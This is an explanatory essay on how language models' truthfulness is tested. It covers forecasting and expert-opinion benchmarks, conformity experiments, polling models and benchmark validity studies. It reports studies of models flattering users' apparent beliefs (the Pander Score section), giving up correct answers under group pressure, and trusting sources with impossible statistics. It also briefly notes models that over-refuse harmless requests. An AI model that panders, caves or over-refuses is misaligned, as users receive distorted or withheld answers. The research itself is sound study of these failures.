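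A system can get a good forecasting score without knowing anything the crowd doesn't. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which is roughly the crowd's probability. Dominus (2026) examined the results as of August, when ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had been given. None clearly beat it, once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. A program that repeated the price would therefore have outscored most of the forecasters. Outcome scoring would rightly reward the program's accuracy, but it would not show that the program's probabilities all came from the market.

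### A proof that a computer has checked

In mathematics, an examiner does not even have to wait for an event. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), an AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

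Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a certificate from Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. That check doesn't depend on what computer scientists had believed about the conjecture. People do have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the conjecture, but this is much less work than judging the whole argument. Human experts have also read and understood the proof.

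An examiner can now mark every earlier answer to the question, including those that models gave while it was still open. The theorem was already true then, so the examiner doesn't have to choose which year's answer key to use, as they would for medical questions on which Cochrane has changed its verdict. But very few of the questions people ask language models have an answer that anyone could state in Lean.

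### How sure climate scientists say they are

ClimateX was an early test of whether models can report expert opinion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes assessments of climate research, and its authors often end a sentence with a label such as "medium confidence", based on how much good evidence there is and how far scientists agree. To build ClimateX, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements from three reports, with labels of low, medium, high or very high confidence. They removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to restore them.

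The best model, GPT-4, got 47.0% right after seeing four examples and 44.3% without them. Three college-educated people with no expertise in climate science got about 36%. These are low scores, since a model that always gave the most common of the four labels would get at least 25%. When the scientists' confidence went up by one level, GPT-4's average answer went up by only about a third of a level. All three models in the study overstated the scientists' confidence in statements marked as low or medium confidence.

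The same researchers repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

| Test-taker | Labels restored correctly |
|---|---|
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| GPT-4 with four examples (2023) | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| A small classifier trained on the other statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |

Without search, models had barely improved in two years, and with only 300 statements, a gap of one or two points could easily be chance. Most models were still too confident. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer made it even more confident, but past a modest length, the extra reasoning did not improve its accuracy.

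Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models need access to evidence more than time to reason. They may be right, but the IPCC's reports are public and print the label at the end of the sentence, so a model with a search engine could often have found the sentence. Looking it up is a good way to find out what the IPCC's authors said, but a much weaker sign that the model can weigh evidence about the climate.

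The paper describes its subject as calibration, but a model that restored every label would only have matched the scientists' confidence.

### How experts divide

A more demanding report test requires the model to give the whole spread of opinion. Suppose that 10% of a panel strongly agree with a statement, 40% agree, 30% are uncertain, 15% disagree and 5% strongly disagree. A model that answers "agree" has named the most common view, and many tests would give it full marks, but it describes the panel poorly because 60% of the experts said something else. An examiner can measure the error by asking the model for all five percentages, adding up their absolute differences from the real ones, and halving the total. A perfect answer would score 0, and a model that put everyone under "agree" would score 60.

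*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which models had to invent a group of security practitioners whose combined answers would match those in an earlier survey about handling alarms. Each model did this ten times. The survey had only 20 respondents, so a model that reproduced the profession's true opinion exactly would still lose marks. If a profession divides evenly over a yes-or-no question, a random sample of 20 will differ from the true split by about 9 percentage points on average.

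Other recent studies compare a model's single verdict with the experts' most common one. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, gave 15 models 885 statements from a long-running survey of leading academic economists and told the models to answer as an expert economist would. Gemini 3.0 Flash did best, matching the economists' most common answer on 64.6% of the statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one step of that answer on 96.6%. Models did worse where the economists disagreed or were unsure, which accounted for most of the fall in their scores on recent statements. The models therefore seem to report the profession's settled views more accurately than its disputes, though testing them on the full spread of economists' answers would show this more directly.

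The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of cases and the models in only 0.1%. Gürdal and Torul regard this as a distortion caused by training models to be cautious. The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figure is based on individual answers. If one in eight economists strongly agreed with each statement, "strongly agree" would never be the most common answer, so a model that always gave the most common answer would never choose it.

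The paper's criticism of the models' confidence has a similar weakness. The paper calls Grok 4.1 severely miscalibrated because it rated its confidence at 8.4 out of 10 on average but matched the economists only 45.2% of the time. However, the prompt asked for a view on economics, so the model was presumably rating its confidence that its view was right, not that economists would agree. The mismatch shows overconfidence only if the economists' most common answer is right. The paper concedes in a footnote that its measure does not separate agreement with the dominant view from correctness.

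In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues compared models with an international panel that had voted on proposals for what surgeons should report about these operations. The models ranked the proposals in roughly the panel's order. But they generally rated proposals too favourably, so their ratings did not reliably separate the ones the panel had endorsed from the ones it had disputed.

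A model that could predict every expert's vote would get full marks on a test scored on reporting expert opinion, but its score would not show whether the experts are right. Similarly, a historian's accurate account of what phrenologists in 1830 believed about the bumps on people's heads is no evidence for phrenology.

### When a better forecast is a worse imitation

In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues had language models play economists who take part in a regular survey of predictions about the American economy. The models received descriptions of real participants and the economic data available at the time. Their predictions resembled the economists' but were often more accurate, particularly for the medium and long term. Where a model's prediction was more accurate because it differed from the economists', it would score higher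 on an outcome test and lower on a report test. Training the model to imitate the economists perfectly would remove that improvement.

Sometimes only one of the two scores is available. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests panels of language models that estimate risks in several rounds, as panels of human experts do in the Delphi method. Where possible, it compares the panels' estimates with measured results, such as how often AI systems had solved particular tasks. The panels also estimated how likely attackers would be to create working malware with an AI system's help, but those estimates could be compared only with the estimates of human cybersecurity experts.

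Each version of the malware question described the hardest task the AI system could solve. The models and the human experts disagreed most when that task was "Unbreakable", for which the models estimated 51–61% and the experts 30–39%. The experts had pointed out that this task was easier than people's solving time suggested, so the solving time may have misled the models. That is a plausible reason to prefer the experts' figure, but nobody had observed how often such attackers succeed, so the comparison doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

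### Which questions each kind of test can cover

Outcome tests can only use questions that someone can settle, and in practice they mostly use ones that will be settled soon. A system appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. Many questions that experts disagree about have no date by which they will be settled. For example, employment figures alone cannot show whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, because nobody observes what the same economy would have done without the change.

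Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains why forecasts about causes are hard to score. An examiner can ask how the economy will do if the Democrats win an election, and check the answer if they do win. But a bad economy might be the reason they win, so a correct forecast would not show that their victory had harmed it. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions than on ordinary ones. It is now experimenting with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to measure the effect of the change. However, a system's skill at predicting the game may not carry over to real economies.

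Success on one subject does not guarantee success on another either. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the progress of AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous problems in mathematics. One such miss would prove little, but repeated misses in the same direction are evidence of bad calibration. A system's excellent average score would have led people to trust its forecasts on this subject.

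Tests scored on reporting expert opinion can include questions that nobody can settle yet. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios of early breast cancer* (Oseledchyk, Weber and Kasenda, 2026) used 81 questions from a conference where specialists vote on treatments because the evidence is ambiguous. A test scored by outcomes would have to leave out most of these questions, at least until someone ran the trials.

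A test scored on reporting expert opinion needs a good survey, with a date because opinions change, and a rule for who counts as an expert. Gürdal and Torul's study used a panel of 179 economists, many of them at a few famous universities. Its answer key left out "no opinion" responses and abstentions, which made up 17.9% of the possible answers. A model that accurately described what economists in general think might score badly against that panel.

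The rule for weighting experts can decide which side has the majority. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compares a model's answers with a survey of 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science about how far scientific theories describe reality. Both groups have some claim to expertise on that question. If 40% of the physicists and 70% of the philosophers accepted a statement, the overall share accepting it would be 48% with every person weighted equally, but 55% with the two professions weighted equally. A model that answered "most experts agree" would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second.

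## Experiments that set other voices against the evidence

Outcome tests and report tests score the answers a model gives on its own. An experimenter can also ask a question twice, the second time after telling the model what others have said, and see whether the answer changes. Psychologists did this with people in the 1950s, and many experiments on language models still borrow from their designs.

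### Asch's lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which groups of seven to nine male college students said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were secretly working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all named the same wrong line. People judging alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced such a majority accepted its wrong answer 36.8% of the time, though about a quarter of them never did.

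A single opponent had little effect, producing errors in 3.6% of rounds. The error rate rose to 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities, up to fifteen people, added little more. Participants made a quarter as many errors when they had an ally who gave the right answers. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.2 Effects of Others' Examples and Opinions*, later experimenters found considerable conformity everywhere, with some decline in North America after the 1950s and some variation between cultures.

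Asch also interviewed the students. Some of those who yielded had quickly decided that they were wrong and the others were right, while some had gone along to avoid spoiling his results. Some of those who held out had come to believe that the majority was right, but thought they had a duty to report what they saw. A student's answer, right or wrong, was therefore an unreliable guide to what he believed.

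*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named the two reasons for yielding to others. A person under informational influence accepts what others say "as evidence about reality", while a person under normative influence goes along to meet their expectations. Informational influence is close to deference and normative influence is one form of conformity, but psychologists and most papers about language models use "conformity" for both.

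Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment with 101 students. Some sat face to face with three confederates. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights showed them what they took to be other students' answers. Over 24 rounds in which the majority was wrong, students averaged 7.1 errors face to face and 5.9 behind the partitions. The majority's answers were the same in both settings, so the extra errors presumably came from being watched. Students who first wrote down their own answer on an unsigned sheet averaged fewer than two errors in either setting.

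In another version, students behind partitions could win theatre tickets if their group was among the most accurate, and their errors rose to 12.5. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to normative influence, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the group. But a prize for accuracy also gives the other members a reason to look carefully, which makes their answers better evidence, so even this experiment did not completely separate the two influences.

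### What an experiment has to vary

Suppose a model has a credence of 30% that Lake Oren was once part of the sea, and answers "No". It is then told that six geologists say yes. By Bayes' rule, how much its credence should change depends on the geologists and on how much information it already had.

| Situation | Justified credence in "yes" | Justified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent geologists, each right 60% of the time | 83% | Yes |
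| Six geologists, five of whom copied the first | 39% | No |
| Six independent geologists who do no better than a coin toss | 30% | No |
| Six independent geologists, each right 60% of the time, but the model began at 1% | 10% | No |

A model that defers would change its answer only in the first situation, while a model that conforms would change it in all four. An experimenter who tests only the first situation sees both models switch to "Yes" and cannot tell them apart. To distinguish them, she has to vary the reliability of the sources, their independence, and the strength of the model's own evidence.

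Language models might conform for a reason that Asch didn't have to consider. They learn by continuing text, so a model might repeat an answer simply because it appears six times in the prompt, without anything like a wish to fit in.

### Groups with a good or bad record

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) varied the reliability of the group. Their benchmark, BenchForm, contains 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. Each of 11 models answered them alone and then again after reading scripted answers from other "agents". In the simplest misleading condition, six agents gave a wrong answer. In the Trust condition, the agents answered correctly in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer. In the Doubt condition, they answered wrongly in earlier rounds and then gave the correct answer. Nobody told the model which of the earlier answers were right.

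The conformity rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly alone that it then got wrong in the group. For the largest model in each of five families, it averaged 23.5% when the group had no record, 31.3% in the Trust condition and 47.2% in the Doubt condition.

Deference could explain the rise in the Trust condition, because a source with a good record deserves more weight. The rate for Llama 3 70B also rose with the number of earlier rounds, from 33.9% after one round to 44.4%. In the Doubt condition, models gave up a correct answer that the whole group endorsed, so "conformity" is a misleading name for the change. If a group has been wrong every time, its support for an answer is a reason to suspect that answer, so some of these changes may have been sensible distrust. The models may also have just continued a pattern of disagreement, since the transcript in the paper's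 printed example has the model disagreeing with the group in the earlier discussion.

BenchForm also gives a rough indication of whether models weigh their own evidence. Qwen2 7B, a small model, followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. It adopted the group's correct answer on 98.7% of the questions it had missed and, when the group was wrong, gave up its own answer on 95.3% of the questions it had got right. Qwen2 72B did so on 56.1% and 28.9%, respectively. Models tend to be less sure of answers they get wrong, so the larger model's greater readiness to give up its wrong answers looks more like deference. The benchmark can therefore partly separate deference from conformity, but it does not vary whether the agents reached their answers independently.

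### Missing words and bowls of fruit

Asking a model the same question many times can measure its own evidence more directly. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) gave six leading models ten sentences, each with a missing word. Each model filled each blank 100 times, and its answers showed which words it preferred and how strongly. GPT-6 Luna, for instance, most often called the destruction of a rainforest "relentless". Each model then chose a word from a list, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all chosen a word it liked less.

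With ten participants, the popularity of a model's second, third or fourth choice rose by 49 percentage points on average. The increase was 30 points for words the model had never written but that were close in meaning to its favourite, 24 points for somewhat close words, and zero for words with a very different meaning. Increasing the number of participants from five to ten made little difference, just as large majorities added little in Asch's experiment.

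The models thus conformed when their own preference was weak and resisted when it was strong, as a deferring model would. They almost never accepted a plainly wrong answer, whereas Asch's students did so more than a third of the time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou label the first setting informational and the second closer to normative, without claiming that a model feels social pressure. The second label is doubtful, since a model that never wrote a near-synonym in 100 attempts may still rate it as a good word. The participants also had no stated expertise, so the experiment does not test whether a model would defer more to a lexicographer than to a stranger.

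Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, isolated conformity for the sake of fitting in by using a question with no right answer. They told each of six models that it privately preferred, say, apples as the fruit to display in a meeting room, and that other members of its group preferred bananas. They then varied whether the ballot carried names, whether the vote would affect later evaluations, and whether the group would go on working together. None of these facts is evidence about which fruit to display, so a model that defers to others only because it treats their views as evidence should ignore them.

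Four of the six models followed the others more often when the ballot was named, and five did so when their vote would also count in an evaluation. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the evaluation. Five models also followed the others more often in a separate condition, where the researchers said that the others had seen the room's walls and lighting, which is a reason to listen to them.

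This is the cleanest separation of the two influences in these studies, because each condition changes only one. It doesn't show whether a model that goes along with others about bananas would also do so about the dose of a drug. A model might also have treated the mention of an evaluation as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

### Four sources and an impossible statistic

Advisers in real life come with evidence, which may be good or bad. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They showed six models workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. The researchers changed how one source, the focal source, supported its estimate, and how many of the others agreed with it. The model then gave its own estimate, ŷ. The Source Preference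 Index measures how far the model followed the focal source:

$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

Here *a* is the focal source's estimate and *c* is the average estimate of the other sources that take a position. A model scores 0 if its estimate matches *c* and 1 if it matches *a*.

In one trial, the consensus was about 82% and an analyst said 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, which is impossible in this setting because a sample of 2,400 should give a width of about 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and proposed an estimate of 52–55%, which is an index of between 0.82 and 0.91.

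When the focal source stood alone against the others, the models followed it about as far with impossible statistics as with valid ones.

| Model | SPI, valid statistics | SPI, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

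The models usually had the knowledge to do better. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the focal source's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model spotted the impossible interval at least 95% of the time, so ignorance can't explain why they had trusted it. The models rarely spotted an impossible *p*-value in a marketing example, even in isolation, so ignorance can explain why they trusted that one.

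Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting doesn't help, because instructions to check the statistics made models trust valid numbers less as well. Their figures are a little more encouraging, since a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for made both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 better at telling impossible statistics from valid ones. With the checklist, Opus 4.5's index fell to 0.28 for impossible statistics but only to 0.50 for valid ones, and GPT-5.4's fell to 0.26 and 0.54. The checklist is unrealistic, though, because anyone who could write it would already know what was wrong.

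This experiment separates the appearance of reliability from the reality. A model that sides with a lone analyst against three colleagues defers for the right kind of reason, that the analyst seems to have done the work, but it doesn't check whether he has. This failure isn't conformity, because the model goes against the majority. The models rejected methods described in jargon from the wrong field, so technical language alone didn't persuade them. An examiner who saw only that a model had followed the better-documented source would probably credit it with good judgement.

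### The Pander Score

In ordinary use, the other voice is usually the user's. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a model's answer moves towards what the user seems to believe. They built a continuous measure because a test that records only whether the answer changes would miss a shift from "almost certainly not" to "there is some debate".

They began with 349 claims, such as that daily social media use raises teenagers' anxiety by more than a certain amount. For each claim, other models wrote 32 prompts, some implying that the user believed it and some that the user doubted it. Two judging models read each prompt and each reply and estimated the credence it expressed, by asking what someone who wrote it would consider a fair bet on the claim. The researchers dropped cases on which the judges differed by more than 0.2. They then fitted a line for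 each claim:

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \,\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

Here *v* is the user's apparent credence and *c* is the credence expressed in the reply. The constant α allows for some claims being more plausible than others, and the slope β measures how strongly the reply follows the user. The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. Log odds appropriately give a move from 95% to 99% much more weight than one from 50% to 55%, because the first move needs much stronger evidence.

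A model with a score of 28 that gave an undecided user a probability of 50% would give about 65% to a user who was 90% sure the claim was true, and about 35% to a user who was 90% sure it was false. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 28 in conversation, the highest of the leading models. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 16, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1. Every model scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, such as writing a sign or a report, and the leading models' scores then ranged from 17 to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered.

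They call what they measure "epistemic deference", but they deliberately removed most of what could justify deferring. The claims concern public questions on which users are unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and the judges screened out prompts that offered new evidence. A user's opinion may still be slight evidence, so the ideal slope could be a little above zero, but a slope of 28 is hard to defend. The score is therefore a fairly good measure of conformity to users.

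The test cannot measure justified deference, because it never gives the model a good reason to change its position. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would do well. Such a model might still insist that Lake Oren was once part of the sea after Vera told it about her ledger, and she could not have predicted this from its Pander Score. A second set of prompts with real evidence would show whether a model that ignores opinions also responds to evidence. The scores also depend on who writes the prompts. Two models wrote them, and in conversation every model tested scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's, though the order of the models hardly changed.

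### Polling models

None of these studies varies whether the other voices are independent, and independence matters most when people poll language models to find the truth. Asking several models, or one model several times, and taking the majority answer is easy, and Condorcet's theorem makes it look promising as long as the errors are independent.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested it on questions whose answers a program cannot check. (The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.) Five models answered yes/no questions from four sets. Each model answered each question 25 times, giving 125 votes per question. The researchers combined the votes in five ways, including majority voting, weighting by confidence and the surprisingly popular rule. No method consistently beat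 a single answer from one model.

On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, the majority of a model's own 25 answers was almost exactly as accurate as its average single answer for three models, and 2 and 6 points more accurate for the other two. With only 100 questions, gains of this size could be due to chance. The forecasting questions are weaker evidence than they seem, because every method did about as well as guessing on them. If none of the models knows anything about an event, combining their votes won't help, whether or not they share errors.

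The results on 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam are more striking. Single answers were right only 10–28% of the time, much less often than coin tosses would be, and majority voting made little difference. The exam's filter against questions that leading models got right explains part of this, but the five models in this study were not the ones used for the filter, and they mostly made the same mistakes. (Some of the exam's keys are wrong, so a few of the "mistakes" may have been correct.)

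To find the source of the agreement, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more than expected by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. Shared facts from training texts cannot explain this, so the models must also share habits of guessing. These habits matter most on questions that the models have learned little about, which are also the ones where people would most like a second opinion.

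*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a much better result for polling. One strong model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the agreement of other models to choose among them. On the benchmark with the largest gain, this method selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the strong model's own solutions. The paper attributes the gain to models making different mistakes.

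The two results are compatible because the problems differ. A long calculation can go wrong in hundreds of ways, so two models that make separate mistakes will rarely reach the same wrong number, and agreement is good evidence that both are right. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so everyone who errs gives the same answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues say that aggregation succeeds in mathematics because something external checks the answers, but the jury had no such checker. It seems that agreement can be evidence of truth wherever wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Even in mathematics, they sometimes coincide. On one set of competition problems, when several models erred on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

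### When models consult one another

Models that talk before they vote could correct one another's mistakes. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) examined how this consultation affects the use of disagreement as a warning sign. A hospital could use a system that answers when its agents agree and passes the question to a doctor when they don't. This works only if the agents disagree more often on questions the system gets wrong.

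Three copies of a model, each in the role of a different medical specialist, analysed an exam question separately and voted. They then read a short report summarizing all three analyses and voted again. The experiment used three models, 1,272 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and 2,000 Vietnamese questions. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B on the American questions.

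| Measure | Before consultation | After consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous vote | 81.2% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 89.9% | 84.5% |
| Questions on which all three agreed on a wrong answer | 8.2% | 15.0% |

To measure how well low agreement predicts errors, the researchers calculated the probability that a wrong final answer would have less agreement than a right one, counting ties as half. A useless signal gives 50%. Across the three models and two exams, the figure was 62–69% for the votes before consultation and 54–57% for the votes after it. Consultation did not noticeably improve the answers, since the final ones were about as accurate as a majority of the first votes.

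The warning signal weakened because dissenters gave in almost as often when they were right as when they were wrong. When the first vote was two to one, a dissenter who had the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59–72% of cases, and a dissenter who was wrong adopted the majority's answer in 63–78%. Nguyen and colleagues then simulated two kinds of dissenter. If dissenters yielded equally often whether they were right or wrong, the signal fell to about 55%, as it had in the experiment. If only the mistaken ones yielded, the votes became just as unanimous but the signal stayed at 61–68%, which suggests that growing agreement does not weaken the signal by itself.

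This looks like conformity, but a sensible dissenter might do the same. On the American questions that divided Qwen3-32B two to one, the majority was right 60.5% of the time and the dissenter only about 28%. A dissenter with no better way of judging would more than double its chance of being right by always switching, which is Raz's argument for following an authority. But deference can also make the vote less informative. Once the dissenter has deferred, its vote repeats the others' opinion, and a unanimous vote no longer shows that three analyses led to the same answer.

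The experiment separates the two better than most because it records each agent's initial answer and whether it matched the exam key. The same pattern appeared when the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a report, and when the council consisted of three different models.

The simple remedy is to record the votes before the agents consult. With Qwen3-32B on the American questions, a system that referred the fifth of questions with the least agreement to a doctor would get 10.2% of the rest wrong if it used the votes from before the consultation, and 15.5% if it used the votes from after it. If it referred no questions, it would get 16.7% wrong.

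### Answer keys made by a vote of models

Test writers who lack the money or patience to consult experts may let models vote on the answer key. The key then records what models tend to say. Deference-based scoring is defensible when the people deferred to are better informed than the model being tested, but the voting models may not be, and they often make the same mistakes.

A model that shares the key's errors can then outscore a more accurate one, as with a faulty expert key. Suppose the key is the majority answer of five models and is right on 90% of yes/no items. A sixth model that is also right on 90%, and shares six in ten of its errors with the key, would score 92%. A model that is right on 94% but errs independently of the key would score about 85%.

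Adding voters from the same background would hardly help. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a study of panels of language-model judges, indicates the scale of the problem. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, nine votes are worth only two independent votes if the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.44. If each judge is right 80% of the time and nothing favoured either answer beforehand, agreement among nine independent judges would justify odds of about 262,000 to 1, while agreement between two would justify odds of 16 to 1.

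More votes can make an answer key slightly worse. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes models that judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of correct solutions accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. If most judgements favour a wrong solution, collecting more of them makes the majority more likely to accept it.

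A cautious test writer might keep only the items on which all the models agree. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, an answer key made this way from the first votes would have been wrong on 6–20% of the American items it kept, depending on the model, and on 20–36% of the Vietnamese ones. A key made from the votes after consultation would have been wrong on 8–29% and 27–46%, respectively. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but the errors left after discarding disputed items would still be mainly those the models share, which are the most important ones for a test of truthfulness to detect.

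A voting key is better when its models come from different developers, because they disagree more and so expose more of the doubtful items. On the Vietnamese questions, three different models were unanimous before consultation 39.6% of the time, compared with 72.3% for three copies of Qwen3-32B. A test writer can also publish the first votes with the key, so that users can see which answers were close. But to find out how often the unanimous answers are wrong, the test writer would have to check a random sample of them against something other than another model, such as a calculation, a measurement or a document.

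## Statistical studies of whether benchmarks measure separate things

Checking single answers against a measurement or a document does not show what a model's total score measures. Researchers study that by comparing the scores of many models on many tests. If a truthfulness test ranks models in the same order as a school mathematics test, someone who already has the mathematics scores learns little from the truthfulness scores.

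### How psychologists check a test

Psychologists had this problem before computer scientists did. An employer who gives applicants a block puzzle can later compare their scores with how well they do the job. Job performance is then the criterion, an outside measure for checking the puzzle. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that when no single criterion is good enough, as with anxiety, a researcher has to ask which property best explains the whole pattern of results.

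In their example, students' scores on a new test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.) The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but hardly at all with the students' career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

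Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those from a different method of measuring the same property, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with measures of other properties. To check both, a researcher measures at least two properties by at least two methods, because tests with the same format can produce similar scores even when they measure different properties.

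The table gives three invented sets of results for four tests that many models have taken. Two measure knowledge and two measure honesty, and each pair has one multiple-choice test and one with free-form answers.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two knowledge tests | Property | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| The two honesty tests | Property | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
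| The two multiple-choice tests | Format | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The two free-form tests | Format | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge and free-form honesty | Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Free-form knowledge and multiple-choice honesty | Neither | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

In Set A, tests of the same property correlate more strongly than tests of different properties, as a test writer would hope. In Set B, tests correlate when they share a format, so the scores mostly reflect how well models handle that format. In Set C, all the tests correlate strongly, so the scores give no evidence that honesty is separate from knowledge. A researcher who had given only the two honesty tests would see correlations of 0.60 in Set A, 0.20 in Set B and 0.80 in Set C, and would wrongly think Set C was the best.

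In real data, measures of the same trait often correlate less with one another than with measures of other traits. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's honesty and also took a word-association test. The ratings of honesty correlated 0.78 with ratings of motivation at school, but only 0.12 with honesty as measured by the word-association test. Perhaps the children gave high ratings on everything to classmates they liked. A test of social intelligence failed instead because it overlapped with a test of general mental ability. Three of its parts correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of the mental ability test.

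### Fifty-three models on fifty-six benchmarks

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 meant to measure capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and 39 meant to measure safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable. The instructions for one of these required one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

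Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, correlations between safety tests with the same label, such as two tests of refusal or two tests of bias, were often close to zero or negative. The average correlation between capability tests with the same label was 0.29 higher than between safety tests with the same label. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since a word like "bias" may cover several things that need not go together. Still, a good score on one bias test gives little reason to expect a good score on another.

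The capability tests had the opposite problem, because tests of different capabilities, apart from summarization, correlated as highly on average as tests of the same capability. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, and assuming separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning hardly improved their predictions. They classed TruthfulQA as a test of knowledge.

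The method can detect when benchmarks measure separate things. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless requests that sounded harmful, with a correlation of −0.42 between the two scores.

Desai and colleagues found that a test's format strongly affected how it ranked models. Race and gender versions of the same bias benchmark ranked models much more similarly than two gender-bias tests from different benchmarks did, with correlations 0.72 higher on average. They also compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether a language model had marked the answers strongly predicted which tests would agree, with a regression weight of 0.53. Having the same label did not help predict agreement (weight −0.06). The result held when they replaced their default marking model with another.

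All the tests in this comparison that a language model marked were refusal tests, so the effect of the marker is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. This weakens the finding about marking. The best sign of a format effect in this comparison is a single multiple-choice refusal test, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal tests.

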